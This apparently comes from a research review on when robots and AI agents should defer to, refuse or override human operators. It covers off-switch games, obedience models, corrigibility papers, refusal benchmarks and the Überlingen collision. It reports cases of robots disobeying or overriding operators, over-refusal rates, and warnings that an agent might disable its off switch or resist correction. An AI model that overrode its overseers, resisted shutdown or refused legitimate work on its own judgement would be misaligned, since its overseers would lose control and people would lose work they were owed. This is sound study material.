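Waiting for a perfect judge is better than acting, because the judge blocks only bad actions. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that this holds whatever the robot believes, as long as it thinks the action could turn out either good or bad. With a fallible human, waiting is better only if 8 − 10e is greater than 6, so e must be below 0.2.

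This rule applies to disagreements, because waiting changes the result only when the human says stop. If the human's error rate e is 0.1, the human wrongly stops 8% of all actions (0.8 × 0.1) and rightly stops 18% (0.2 × 0.9). A stopped action is therefore bad with probability 0.18/0.26, or 69%, and the robot should obey. At an error rate of 0.2, the probability is exactly 50%. At 0.3 it is 37%, so the robot would do better to carry on.

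The limit on e depends on the stakes and on how sure the robot is:

| Chance that the action is bad | Gain if good, loss if bad | Best choice without the human | Wait if e is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 10, 10 | act (worth 6) | 0.20 |
| 0.20 | 10, 30 | act (worth 2) | 0.43 |
| 0.20 | 10, 50 | switch off (worth 0) | 0.44 |
| 0.05 | 10, 10 | act (worth 9) | 0.05 |
| 0.01 | 10, 10 | act (worth 9.8) | 0.01 |

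The last row shows the danger of overconfidence. If the robot estimates the chance of a bad action at 1% when it is really 20%, it will ignore a human who errs 10% of the time. Its average payoff is then 6, when it could have been 7.

Making every robot very unsure of itself would also make robots less useful, because they would sometimes wait when they should act. If the real chance of a bad action is 2%, acting is worth 9.6, while waiting for the same human is worth 8.8. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found in simulations that the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence, and that excess uncertainty reduced its usefulness more when it had more actions to choose from.

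### Errors that depend on the stakes

A fixed error rate is a simplification. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' model of a fallible human, mistakes become rarer as the stakes rise. The probability that the human allows an action worth U points is 1/(1 + e^(−U/β)), where e is about 2.718 and β measures how error-prone the human is. With β = 5, the human makes the wrong decision 45% of the time when 1 point is at stake, 12% of the time when 10 points are, and almost never when 50 are.

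In this model, the human makes fewer errors when more is at stake, so the same human can deserve deference on large questions but not on small ones. If an action has a 0.8 chance of being good and a 0.2 chance of being bad, the robot should wait for the human when the values are +10 and −10, but act when they are +1 and −1. If the human's error rate were fixed, multiplying both values by the same number would not change the robot's choice. A fixed rate may be more realistic in an emergency, when high stakes often come with exhaustion and poor information.

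For a robot whose belief about the action's value is a bell curve, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive a general formula:

advantage of waiting = σ² × s − |μ| × c

- μ is the average value the robot expects, and σ² is the variance, a measure of its uncertainty.
- s is how steeply the human's chance of allowing the action rises with its value.
- c is the chance that the human overrules the robot's best guess.

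The first term is the benefit of the human's knowledge. The second is what the robot would lose if the switch went off at random, for example because of a lightning strike. When the human's decision is unrelated to the action's value, s is 0 and waiting has no advantage. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car knows what it should do and the toddler doesn't understand driving, so it would be irresponsible to offer the toddler an off switch.

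### Learning preferences from orders

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) models a human who can order any available action, not only a shutdown, and a robot that then decides whether to obey. Each action has features, such as speed or noise, and the human gives each feature a weight. The reward for an action is the weighted sum of its features. The human knows the weights, but the robot has to infer them from the orders.

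The human is more likely to order better actions, but sometimes orders a worse one. Milli and colleagues call the full model a supervision POMDP, but analyse a simpler version in which the robot's action in one round does not affect the next. They measure the robot's obedience, which is how often it follows the order, and its autonomy advantage, which is how much more reward it earns on average than a robot that follows every order.

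Suppose a hospital robot can carry samples by a fast route or a smooth one. Its operator prefers the smooth route but gives the wrong order one time in five. A robot that always obeys takes the wrong route 20% of the time. A second robot starts with no idea which route the operator prefers, then receives four orders for the smooth route and one for the fast. Each order is four times as likely if it matches the operator's preference, so the odds in favour of the smooth route are 4³, or 64 to 1. If the next order is for the fast route, the odds drop to 16 to 1. The robot is still 94% sure that the operator prefers the smooth route, so it treats the order as a mistake and disobeys.

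Milli and colleagues prove several results about such robots:

- A robot that chooses the best action according to its average estimate of the weights never does worse, on average, than one that always obeys. The ordered action is always among its options, so it departs from the order only when it expects another action to be better.
- As the robot learns the true weights, it comes to follow only the orders that are best for the human. Its advantage then reaches the highest possible value.
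- Obeying every order is the best policy only if the human never makes a mistake.

A robot can gain more by disobeying an error-prone human than a reliable one, but the gain takes longer because an error-prone human's orders are weaker evidence of what they want. Simulations with ten actions and ten features showed both effects.

The way a robot estimates the weights affects its initial obedience. The maximum likelihood estimate is the set of weights that makes the orders so far most probable, with no prior assumptions about what people usually want. If the size of the weights is capped, a robot using this estimate obeys the first order whenever some set of weights would make the ordered action the best one. No other estimation method makes a robot more obedient to the first order. The theoretically best robot starts with prior assumptions and may disobey even the first order.

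The maximum likelihood estimate is also more robust to the robot being wrong about how error-prone the human is. Such a mistake multiplies every weight in the estimate by the same number, which leaves the ranking of the actions unchanged, but it can change what the theoretically best robot does.

### When a preference is missing from the model

These guarantees assume that the robot's list of features includes everything the human cares about. Suppose the hospital operator orders the fast route because a patient is bleeding, but the robot's model has no feature for urgency. The calculation doesn't change, so the robot is still 94% sure that the order is a slip and takes the smooth route. Milli and colleagues warn that the autonomy advantage can turn into "rebellion regret".

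Milli and colleagues simulated robots whose list of features was too short or too long. Robots with missing features obeyed less than they should have, and some earned less than they would have by following every order. Robots with extra, irrelevant features obeyed more than a robot with the correct list and still earned more than one that always obeyed. A longer list gives the robot more ways to make sense of an order, so fewer orders look like mistakes. They therefore recommend giving robots too many features rather than too few.

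They also propose a check that a robot can run on itself. A maximum likelihood robot with the right features should obey nearly every order that it considers on its own, as if it were the human's first. The check has three steps:

1. The robot follows every order for an initial period, which was ten orders in the simulations.
2. For each of these orders, it estimates the weights from that order alone and works out whether it would have obeyed.
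3. If it would have obeyed nearly all of them, it starts using its own judgement. Otherwise it concludes that its model is missing something and keeps obeying.

Suppose a robot knows only the speed and energy efficiency of three routes. The first route is best on both, the second is in the middle on both, and the third is worst on both. If the operator orders the second route, perhaps because the first passes a ward where patients are asleep, no weights on speed and energy can make it the single best choice. A few orders like this among the first ten would indicate that a feature is missing. In the simulations, robots that ran this check did better than those that didn't when features were missing, and just as well when none were.

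The check is much weaker when there are few options. With only two, some set of weights can explain either order, as long as the options differ in at least one feature the robot tracks. The hospital robot with its two routes would therefore pass the check and still ignore the order for the bleeding patient. The same would happen with a search robot choosing between two passages.

The humans in these experiments were simulated and followed the formula that the robot assumed. Milli and colleagues acknowledge that real people don't. They conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to follow orders, but should err on the side of obedience until their models are better.

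### When each side knows something different

In the off-switch game, the human knows everything the robot knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops that assumption. In its main example, an AI assistant has code for deleting files on a person's computer. The person knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the assistant knows whether the code is of the old or the new type. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

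| Operating system | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always waits for permission, the person's best rule is to refuse on version 1.0 and agree on version 2.0, which gives an average payoff of (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. If the assistant instead runs old code without asking and waits only when the code is new, the average rises to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75. The best policy therefore includes acting without permission, even though the person is perfectly rational and both sides have the same payoffs. This is because old code can do little harm, and a person who doesn't know whether the code is old or new would block it on version 1.0, where it works.

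Garber and colleagues prove that if one side has all the relevant information the other has, it can make every decision without any loss. A robot that detects only what its operator sees can therefore always defer to a rational operator, while a robot that detects everything the operator sees and more never needs to defer. In most human-robot teams, each side has information the other lacks. For example, the operator may know the building while the robot has data on the state of its own wheels.

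Giving the person more information can lead the robot to defer less. In a variant with three versions (1.0, 1.1 and 2.0) and two types of code, a person who sees only the first digit can't tell 1.0 from 1.1, and the assistant does best by always deferring. When the person sees the full number, the assistant does best by running one type of code without asking and deferring only on the other. The average payoff rises from 1 to 1.33, but the person controls fewer decisions. Letting the assistant send a short message before it acts can also lead it to defer less. But if it can tell the person everything it has observed, it can always defer without loss.

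Waiting is also a signal in these examples. A person who knows the assistant's policy can infer that the code is new when the assistant asks for permission. But people may not reason this way, and Garber and colleagues show that giving more information to a person who ignores the signal can make the result worse.

All these results assume that asking the human does not reduce the payoff. In the earlier example with +10 and −10, suppose the delay subtracts 1 point. Waiting is then worth 7 − 10e, and the human's error rate e has to be below 0.1 instead of 0.2. If the delay subtracts 2 points, waiting has no advantage even if the human never makes a mistake.

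### Deference that doesn't depend on uncertainty

Philosophers and AI safety researchers have since questioned whether uncertainty is enough to make a machine defer. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, argues that an AI agent may not value learning, and that even one that does may not learn what people prefer. *The Veto Variable* (2026) cites an earlier result by Carey that an agent with wrong initial beliefs about a person's values or rationality can keep resisting correction within the framework meant to prevent this. It also repeats a warning from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues that a robot with another source of information might disable its off switch, learn what it needs, and only then decide whether to act.

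Another objection, raised in *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025), is that the off-switch result applies only to an agent that is already trying to do what is best for the human, and building one is a difficult open problem. The paper instead describes a way to modify any goal so that an agent pursuing the modified goal accepts updates to it. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) adds a small set of separate rewards to an adapted version of Garber and colleagues' game and proves that these are enough to make the agent accept correction.

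A guarantee like this protects people from an overconfident robot, but it also makes the robot defer to people who are often wrong. In the example with +10 and −10, deferring to a human who errs 30% of the time is worth 5, while acting alone is worth 6. A designer who doubts the robot's estimates may reasonably accept that loss.

*The Oversight Game* (2025) extends the choice to many steps. At each step, an AI agent either acts on its own or asks for oversight. The off-switch game is the special case with a single step. The agent can learn from rewards to act alone when that is safe and to ask when the risk is high, so it doesn't need built-in uncertainty about what the human wants.

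### The numbers a robot would need

The off-switch game comes closer than any other trust model to determining whether a robot should follow its operator, because it combines the robot's uncertainty, the human's reliability and how bad each mistake would be in one rule. These inputs are hard to estimate. If an operator has made 2 mistakes in 20 decisions that the robot could check, the true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 32%. The limit of 0.2 lies well inside that range. More evidence is hard to collect because a robot that obeys an order to stop rarely finds out whether its action would have done harm.

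An error rate measured in ordinary work can also be misleading if the operator and the robot rely on the same faulty map. Suppose the operator wrongly stops 10% of good actions and, because of the map, misses 60% of bad ones. In the example with +10 and −10, waiting gains 0.2 × 0.4 × 10 = 0.8 from the bad actions the operator stops and loses 0.8 × 0.1 × 10 = 0.8 from the good ones, so it has no net benefit. If the operator missed only 10% of bad actions, waiting would have a net benefit of 1.0.

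When the numbers are this uncertain, Milli and colleagues' advice to lean towards obedience is safer for some orders than for others. In the off-switch game, a robot that wrongly obeys an order to stop loses only the benefit of the action. An order to drive forward is riskier, because wrongly obeying it can destroy the robot or kill a person in its way. A robot that can't estimate its operator's error rate therefore has good reason to obey nearly every order to stop, as long as stopping is safe, and to examine orders to move more carefully.

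## Refusing or overriding an operator

The robots in the off-switch game and in Milli and colleagues' simulations disobey when they calculate that the human is probably mistaken. That calculation leaves out whether a robot has any right to disobey. A search operator with an excellent record might order the robot to force open a jammed door while an injured person is lying against it, and the operator's record doesn't make that order any less harmful. Someone in a robotic wheelchair who often takes wrong turns still has the right to decide where to go. A low trust score gives the wheelchair a reason to offer that person directions, but not to choose the destination.

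### Five conditions for accepting a command

Briggs and Scheutz (2015), in *Sorry, I Can’t Do That*, list five conditions that a command should meet before a robot accepts it:

1. Knowledge: the robot knows how to do it.
2. Capacity: the robot is physically able to do it.
3. Goal priority and timing: the robot can do it right now.
4. Social role and obligation: the robot's role obliges it to do this for this person.
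5. Normative permissibility: doing it would not violate a principle, such as avoiding harm.

Most earlier robots that could refuse a request did so only when they didn't know how to carry it out or weren't able to. *Why and How Robots Should Say 'No'* (Briggs, Williams and colleagues, 2021) describes what can go wrong when a robot doesn't also understand roles and property. It might follow a stranger down the street because the stranger asked, or rip a board off the neighbour's fence when a contractor asks for one more floor plank. A better estimate of the contractor's reliability would not prevent the second mistake, because the contractor may be an excellent builder.

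Briggs and Scheutz demonstrated the conditions with a Nao robot standing at the edge of a table. A person tells it to walk forward. The robot has a walking program, its legs work and it has no other task, so the command meets the first three conditions. It meets the fourth because the speaker is the robot's supervisor and the software doesn't reserve walking for a higher role, the administrator. For the fifth, the software applies two rules. The robot adopts a goal if it is obliged to pursue the goal and isn't permitted to leave it undone. It is permitted to leave a goal undone whenever the goal could harm anyone, including the robot.

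At first the robot has no information about the edge, so it accepts the command. The walking program then checks the sonar sensors, which detect no surface ahead, and the robot replies that it can't walk forward because there is no support. It stores the missing surface as a fact. When the person repeats the command, the command fails the fifth condition, and the robot objects that walking is unsafe. The person then promises to catch the robot. The program treats the promise as an exception to the rule about harm, and the robot walks forward the next time the person gives the command.

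That last step needs a trust model but lacks one. The robot accepts the promise without estimating how likely the person is to keep it, like someone in Wagner and Arkin's trust fall who leans back without considering who is behind them. A search robot with the same rules would drive over a hole for any supervisor who said it was covered.

The rule about harm also doesn't include probabilities. At the junction in the damaged building, either passage could be the wrong one, and taking it could harm the survivor by causing a delay. Under a strict reading, the robot could refuse both an order to go right and an order to go left. If only direct physical harm counts and the floor is sound, the robot has no grounds to refuse either order, and it follows the operator whatever its map shows. The conditions are therefore more useful for identifying an improper order than for settling an honest disagreement.

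### Looking past the command to the plan

Trainers teach guide dogs to disobey a handler who tells them to step in front of a car. Mirsky (2025), in *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience*, argues that artificial teammates need a similar ability. Intelligent disobedience, as Mirsky uses the term, goes beyond deciding whether to carry out a single instruction because it also considers the plan behind it. A guide robot might find the next turn safe but recognise that the route leads to a crossing its handler can't manage, and suggest another route before they get there.

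Mirsky uses a five-step model from earlier work with Peter Stone. At the junction, it would work like this:

1. The robot has standing objectives, such as finding the survivor and not hurting anyone.
2. It interprets the immediate instruction, which is to go right.
3. It infers the operator's plan. Perhaps the operator wants to reach a stairwell at the end of the passage.
4. It checks whether the plan conflicts with either set of objectives.
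5. If there is a conflict, it proposes an alternative, asks for clarification or, if necessary, overrides the operator.

The third step could show that there is no real disagreement. If the operator is heading for the stairs, the order to go right is not a claim about where the survivor is. But the model doesn't specify how sure the robot must be of a conflict before it overrides anyone. To decide that, the robot would need estimates of its own reliability and the operator's.

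Mirsky also describes what disobedience could look like at six levels of autonomy:

| Level | What the agent does by itself | Example of disobedience |
|---|---|---|
| 0, none | A factory arm repeats fixed movements | None, though a fault may look like disobedience |
| 1, support | A grammar checker suggests corrections | It corrects a critical error in a legal document after the user dismisses the suggestion |
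| 2, occasional | A robotic vacuum cleans a room | It refuses to continue because a small animal is in the way |
| 3, limited | A surgical robot stitches a wound | It pauses a human's stitching when it detects unexpected bleeding |
| 4, full within constraints | A warehouse robot works in a fenced area | It crosses a restricted zone in an emergency |
| 5, full | A farm management system makes all decisions | It switches the farm to a type of plant outside its mission |

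The level of autonomy is a poor guide to how serious the disobedience is. The vacuum at level 2 only declines to do something, whereas the grammar checker at level 1 changes a legal document against its user's wishes. Mirsky writes, however, that the user keeps the final say at level 1. For a search robot, the more important distinction is between refusing to move, which is often easy to reverse, and moving against orders, which may not be.

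Mirsky would start with settings where people and machines share objectives, clearly define where the machine may act on its own, and leave ultimate control with its human designers. Others can exploit a machine's ability to disobey. Someone who convinces a machine that its safeguards conflict with its mission might get it to abandon them, so Mirsky calls for a second layer of protection around the disobedience.

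### A benchmark for refusals

*When Robots Say No* (Kuzmenko and Shvai, December 2025) presents the Empathic Ethical Disobedience benchmark, a simulation in which programs can practise refusing commands. A simulated person gives a robot a series of commands, some of them risky. The robot receives a noisy estimate of each command's risk, along with the person's mood and trust. It can comply, refuse without explanation, refuse with a neutral, empathic or constructive explanation, ask for clarification, or propose an alternative. Asking for clarification halves the noise in the next risk estimate.

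The benchmark has four main scores. The first, unsafe compliance, is the share of risky commands that the robot obeys and that then cause harm. The second is the number of refusals per episode. The third, F1, runs from 0 to 1 and falls when the robot refuses without justification or does not refuse when refusal is justified. The fourth is the simulated person's average trust.

Kuzmenko and Shvai compared four versions of proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard method of learning by trial and error. The first is plain PPO, and the second adds a memory. The third, masked PPO, blocks unsafe choices, such as complying when the risk is high. The fourth, Lagrangian PPO, adds a penalty for harm and adjusts it during training to keep violations within a set limit. They tested each version with the four personality profiles used in training, and then in a stress test with three new profiles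 and disturbances such as noisier risk estimates. The table lists the result for the familiar profiles first and the stress test second.

| Method | Unsafe compliance | Refusals per episode | F1 | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain PPO | 1.7% / 9.9% | 14.2 / 27.9 | 0.81 / 0.69 | 0.94 / 0.46 |
| PPO with memory | 1.9% / 11.4% | 16.6 / 25.5 | 0.79 / 0.63 | 0.97 / 0.56 |
| Masked PPO | 1.3% / 8.3% | 15.6 / 31.2 | 0.79 / 0.71 | 0.99 / 0.58 |
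| Lagrangian PPO | 1.5% / 8.9% | 16.9 / 30.1 | 0.77 / 0.70 | 0.97 / 0.46 |

Masking had the lowest rate of unsafe compliance in both tests, at 1.3% and 8.3%, though Kuzmenko and Shvai state in their abstract that masking eliminates it. Every method led to far more refusals in the stress test than in the other test, but still allowed more harm.

When a PPO robot was compared with robots following two simpler rules, the safer robots made more unjustified refusals. A robot that always complied had an unsafe compliance rate of 70.2%. One that refused whenever its risk estimate passed a fixed threshold had a rate of 25.8%, with 10.6 refusals per episode, 91% of them justified. The PPO robot had a rate of 0.5%, with 19.2 refusals per episode, 78% of them justified, so it made about four unjustified refusals per episode, compared with about one for the fixed-threshold robot.

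When Kuzmenko and Shvai removed plain PPO's options to ask questions and suggest alternatives, unsafe compliance with familiar profiles rose from 1.7% to 5.0%, and F1 fell from 0.81 to 0.46. Hiding the person's mood raised unsafe compliance less, to 3.1%.

The benchmark's definition of a justified refusal is flawed. It compares the true risk with a threshold that starts at 0.5 and rises as the person's trust or mood gets worse. Suppose trust has a weight of 0.5 and the person's mood is as good as possible. The threshold is then 0.5 for someone with a trust of 1, and 0.8 for someone with a trust of 0.4. If a refusal is justified when the risk exceeds the threshold, a robot should refuse a command with a risk of 0.7 from the first person but obey it from the second. Kuzmenko and Shvai describe a higher threshold as making refusal more likely, which is the opposite of how their threshold rules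 work. In either case, the definition depends on the person's trust in the robot, which doesn't affect how dangerous a task such as lifting a crate is.

The researchers based their model of trust on a survey in which 54 people, mostly aged 18 to 24 and living in Ukraine, read about robots that received risky orders. On a seven-point scale, average trust was 2.84 for robots that complied, 6.11 for those that refused with empathy and 6.20 for those that refused and offered a safer alternative. Every order in the survey was clearly dangerous, so refusing was always right, and the results don't show how people react to a robot that refuses a good order. Similarly, a robot in the simulation can't lose points by overruling an operator who knows better, because the operator never knows anything that the robot doesn't, apart from clarifications, which always help.

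### Refusing, advising or taking control

Vinanzi and colleagues ask whether a robot that distrusts someone should refuse an order outright or only advise strongly against it. Advice can be effective even when the human makes the final decision. In an experiment described by Briggs and colleagues, participants told a Nao robot to knock down towers of soda cans, including a red one it had just finished building in front of them. The robot protested about the red tower, showed signs of distress if the person insisted, and obeyed after three repeated requests. When it protested, nearly everyone who had not saved the red tower for last sent it to another tower. Between a third and a half of participants ended the task before the robot had made all its objections.

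But only a tower of cans was at stake, and people may have given way out of politeness or sympathy. A protest that succeeds for those reasons would succeed just as well when the robot is wrong. An objection that includes evidence, such as the sonar reading at the table edge, gives the operator something to check.

Briggs and colleagues also report that asking for clarification can be the wrong response to a clearly unethical order. They recommend a clear refusal because, in earlier studies, such a question could badly influence the person giving the order and bystanders. This is compatible with the benchmark's results in favour of asking, which concern commands whose risk is uncertain.

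Vinanzi and colleagues' hardest example is a self-driving car that detects signs of impaired driving. They ask whether it should cut off manual control, which might save lives, or respect the driver's freedom. Advising the driver is less useful here because the impairment also affects the driver's ability to judge advice, and other people on the road haven't agreed to the risk. Those are good reasons to let the car intervene, but its detection of impairment could be wrong.

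Suppose 1 trip in 100 has an impaired driver, and the car detects 90% of impaired drivers but also flags 2% of sober ones. In 10,000 trips it would flag 90 impaired drivers and 198 sober ones, so only 31% of flagged drivers would be impaired. Stopping them all would still be worthwhile if stopping an impaired driver prevented, on average, more than 2.2 times as much harm as stopping a sober one caused. That is plausible if the car pulls over gently, but much less so if it strands someone driving an injured child to hospital. A car could also refuse to start, which avoids the danger of taking control from the driver at speed.

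Consent could resolve part of the conflict. If a driver agrees while sober that the car may later take over, the takeover doesn't violate their freedom. Vinanzi and colleagues argue that people should know when a robot is monitoring and evaluating them. They also want checks for bias, which matter more when a robot can take control from someone because of a low score. Informed consent is possible for operators, who can give it during training, but not for a survivor in a collapsed building.

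### Following the advisory instead of the controller

Aviation has settled some questions of authority in advance. Most airliners carry the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which detects nearby aircraft. If two equipped aircraft get too close, it issues coordinated instructions, called resolution advisories, that tell one crew to climb and the other to descend, and the pilots fly the manoeuvres themselves. In 2002, the rules for handling an advisory that conflicted with an air traffic controller's instruction were incomplete and partly contradictory.

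On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev passenger jet and a Boeing cargo jet were approaching each other at the same altitude near Überlingen in southern Germany. The table is based on the official account, *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by the BFU, Germany's air accident investigation agency.

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 21:34:42 | TCAS warns both crews of traffic |
| 21:34:49 | The controller starts telling the Tupolev crew to descend |
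| 21:34:56 | TCAS tells the Tupolev crew to climb and the Boeing crew to descend; the Tupolev begins to descend |
| 21:34:59 | The Tupolev's copilot points out the instruction to climb, and the captain replies that the controller is guiding them down |
| 21:35:03 | The controller repeats the instruction to descend |
| 21:35:10 | TCAS tells the Boeing crew to descend faster |
| 21:35:24 | TCAS tells the Tupolev crew to climb faster |
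| 21:35:32 | The aircraft collide, killing all 71 people on board |

The controller was working alone at two workstations. Maintenance had disabled the direct telephone lines and the visual collision warning on the radar screen, and the controller didn't know the warning was missing. A controller in Karlsruhe saw the danger two minutes before the collision but couldn't get through by phone. The Tupolev crew knew none of this and had no way to find out. Controllers keep aircraft apart on almost every flight, so a trust score based on their general record would have supported the captain's decision, but the crew needed to know how reliable this controller was at that moment.

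The decision involved more than trust in the controller, because TCAS advisories work only if both crews follow them. If two crews judge each case on its merits and each independently follows its advisory 90% of the time, they will move in the same direction 18% of the time (2 × 0.9 × 0.1). The investigators, quoted by the aviation news service FlightGlobal, explain that the system allows only one procedure after an advisory, which is to follow it. The Tupolev's operations manual had instead given air traffic control the highest priority in avoiding collisions.

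Three months after the accident, the BFU recommended that the International Civil Aviation Organization require pilots to follow advisories even when controllers instruct otherwise. *Commission Regulation (EU) No 1332/2011* (2011) made that priority part of EU law. The British version, the UK CAA's *SERA.11014 ACAS resolution advisory (RA)*, requires pilots to follow the advisory immediately unless doing so would endanger the aircraft, and forbids them to manoeuvre in the opposite direction.

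Under the rule, once a pilot reports an advisory, or leaves the assigned path to follow one, the controller is no longer responsible for keeping that aircraft apart from others affected by the manoeuvre. The controller must not try to change the aircraft's path until the pilot reports that the conflict is over. The controller becomes responsible again after acknowledging that the aircraft is back on its assigned path, or after assigning a new path that the crew acknowledges. Under the UK CAA's *SERA.3201 General*, the captain remains responsible throughout for doing whatever will best avoid a collision.

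A rule like this has to appear in every document crews use. EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, later asked for flight manuals to be reported and corrected if their guidance on visually spotting other aircraft might contradict an advisory.

### Taking control at the last moment

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, which the US Air Force began fitting to F-16 fighters in 2014, goes further than TCAS by flying the aircraft itself. It protects pilots who have lost consciousness in a hard turn or lost track of which way is up. The system continually predicts the aircraft's path and compares it with a stored map of the terrain. When there is almost no time left to avoid a crash, it rolls the aircraft upright, pulls it into a climb and returns control to the pilot.

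The system's designers gave it three priorities, in this order: do no harm, do not impede the pilot, and avoid collisions. Acting late serves the second priority, because fighter pilots often fly low on purpose and intervening early would keep interrupting them. Since the system waits until a competent pilot would already have pulled up, it can treat the lack of a response as strong evidence that something is wrong. The pilot can also override the recovery. The system therefore doesn't need a trust score for the pilot's judgement in general.

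Both aviation systems deal with a narrow danger that instruments can measure, and both have a standard manoeuvre that is almost always safer than doing nothing. A search robot could have similar rules for some dangers, such as always stopping at a drop or before hitting a person, no matter who told it to go on. Choosing between passages is different, because no sensor can establish in time which one is right, and neither is safe by default.

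### Predictable authority and preventable harm

The main argument for fixed human authority is that everyone knows in advance what the robot will do. If an operator tells it to turn right, both the operator and the firefighter following it can plan on that. If it causes harm, investigators know who gave the order. When a robot refuses an order, part of the responsibility moves to the people who designed its rules, who may be far away and know nothing about the building. Mirsky notes that a machine that disobeys its user may be doing exactly what its developers intended, and that responsibility becomes harder to assign as machines gain discretion.

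In *Why Robots Must Learn to Tell Us “No”*, published in Scientific American, Briggs and Scheutz argue that robots should be able to refuse orders because people give mistaken or confused ones, stop paying attention, and sometimes try to deceive a robot for their own purposes. A robot that always obeys will carry out harmful orders as well as good ones.

Überlingen supports parts of both arguments. It is strong evidence for deciding on priorities in advance, but regulators chose to put a machine's advisory above a human controller's instruction. It also shows that a clear assignment of responsibility can be misleading. The controller was solely responsible for the traffic, but the BFU also listed as a cause that managers had tolerated single-person night shifts for years. An operator with formal authority over a robot but only a poor camera picture and a failing radio link is in a similar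 position.

The case for letting a robot refuse is therefore strongest when the harm is serious, the robot can detect it reliably, and stopping is safe. In other cases, a robot that objects, gives its evidence and then obeys remains mostly predictable and still gives the operator a chance to notice a mistake.

### Leaving value judgements to people

Webb and Hunt's 2026 plan for search teams leaves value judgements to people. Laws and regulations limit what a team may do, and values guide its choices where the law gives no answer. Their example of a value judgement is whether to sacrifice one life to defuse a bomb and save many. They doubt that designers can program such judgements into a robot before a mission, so they would use variable autonomy, in which control moves between robot and human as the situation changes. The robot would hand over such a decision even if its team trusted it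 completely to search rooms.

The team's written plan would set out the humans' moral and legal responsibility for the robot, the actions the robot may take, and when it must report uncertainty. After the mission, investigators could compare events with the plan to find out whether a failure came from a technical fault, a person acting outside their role, or a gap in the plan. Such a plan would keep much of the clarity of fixed authority while allowing the robot more freedom in routine work.

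The proposal depends on the robot recognising a value judgement. A robot that measures only distance and slope may treat a passage where people have laid out the dead as simply the shortest route. Handing over a decision also takes time. The Tupolev crew had 36 seconds between the instruction to climb and the collision, and a person who receives control with less time than that may be unable to exercise it. Teams that form during an emergency will have little chance to write a plan, so Webb and Hunt suggest standard ones for fields such as the emergency services. Any such plan would also have to specify what the robot does if it asks for a decision and nobody answers. The survivor may die while the robot waits safely, so people have to make that value judgement before the robot goes in.

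## How the models were tested

Before a team lets a robot question orders, it needs evidence that the robot can tell good orders from bad ones. The June 2026 review by Vinanzi and colleagues covers 101 studies and records how researchers tested each model, so readers can use it to assess that evidence across the field.

### Which studies the review covers

Vinanzi and colleagues searched three databases for English-language papers from 2013 to 2023. The title, abstract or keywords had to contain "trust", "human", a term such as "robot" or "autonomous agent", and either "model" or "architecture". The search produced 1,916 records, and 1,429 remained after they removed duplicates, earlier reviews and early-access papers. They cut these to 438 by screening titles and abstracts, then to 101 by reading more closely. Each of these papers includes a quantitative model of trust and an experiment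 that tests it.

The date range excludes Lee and Moray's work on plant operators, which is too early, and language models that judge people, which are too recent. KnowNo and the study of obedience by Milli and colleagues are also missing from the 101, probably because they describe the robot's decision in words that the search terms didn't cover. Vinanzi and colleagues also left out models that came only from a regression on one user study's data, and when a group had published several similar studies, they kept the most recent.

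| Method | How the score arises | Studies |
|---|---|---|
| Deterministic | The same inputs always give the same score, as in a weighted sum of performance and faults | 54 |
| Probabilistic | The program updates probabilities as evidence arrives, as OPTIMo does | 28 |
| Machine learning | The program learns from examples or rewards | 8 |
| Game theory | The program works from a table of payoffs | 2 |
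| Combined | More than one of these | 9 |

Of the 101 studies, 51 model only a person's trust in the robot, 40 model only the robot's trust in a human or another robot, and 10 model both. All 10 two-way models are deterministic, but this finding depends on which studies were selected. The selection excludes the two-way model by Azevedo-Sa and colleagues, which is probabilistic. It includes the later study by Ali and colleagues, which uses similar capability profiles but models trust in only one direction.

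Vinanzi and colleagues also report that no study makes an autonomous vehicle the trustor. The gap is slightly narrower than that, because their table includes a 2022 model by Khattar and Eskandarian that scores human drivers, which they class under generic agents. Even so, very little of this research applies to a car that has to decide whether its driver is fit to drive.

### Simulation and the real world

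Of the 101 studies, 55 ran only in computer simulation, 30 only in the real world and 8 only online, while 8 combined settings. "Online" means that people watched videos or operated a simulation, sometimes in a laboratory. The simulations range from formulas with hand-picked inputs to three-dimensional worlds with realistic physics. Real people operate some of them, including OPTIMo's, but in many a program also simulates the human.

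Simulations are useful for studying disagreement because researchers can replay the same junction with the robot going the other way and see whether the rejected advice would have worked better. However, a simulated operator makes only the mistakes its programmers thought of, often according to the same formula that the robot uses to model operators.

Studies in which the robot does the trusting used real settings more often than the others. According to the review's table, about 20 of those 50 took place entirely in the real world, compared with about 10 of the 51 on natural trust alone. Most of the 20 involve robot arms, which are easy to set up in a laboratory. Only one of the 14 studies of reconnaissance, a category that includes search and rescue, used a real-world setting. In that study, researchers compared the paths that three control methods produced for a coal mine rescue robot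 and how smooth they were, but smoothness does not show whether a path follows the right passage.

### Why a score cannot validate itself

About a quarter of the studies evaluate their model by its own trust score, mainly when the robot is the trustor. A graph of the score can show that the program responds to events as its designers intended, but not whether the score is right.

Suppose a robot gives every operator an initial trust score of 0.5. It adds 0.02 for each instruction that arrives within two seconds of its question and subtracts 0.02 for each slower one. To test this model, researchers ask one operator to answer quickly and another to answer slowly.

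| | Fast operator | Careful operator |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions within two seconds | 18 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| Final trust score | 0.82 | 0.34 |
| Correct instructions | 10 of 20 | 16 of 20 |

The third row shows that the score ranks the two operators in the wrong order. If a robot's map were right 70% of the time and the robot compared these scores with 0.70, it would follow the operator who is right half the time and override the one who is right 80% of the time. Reporting only the first two rows would make the test look like a success, because the score rose for one operator and fell for the other as planned.

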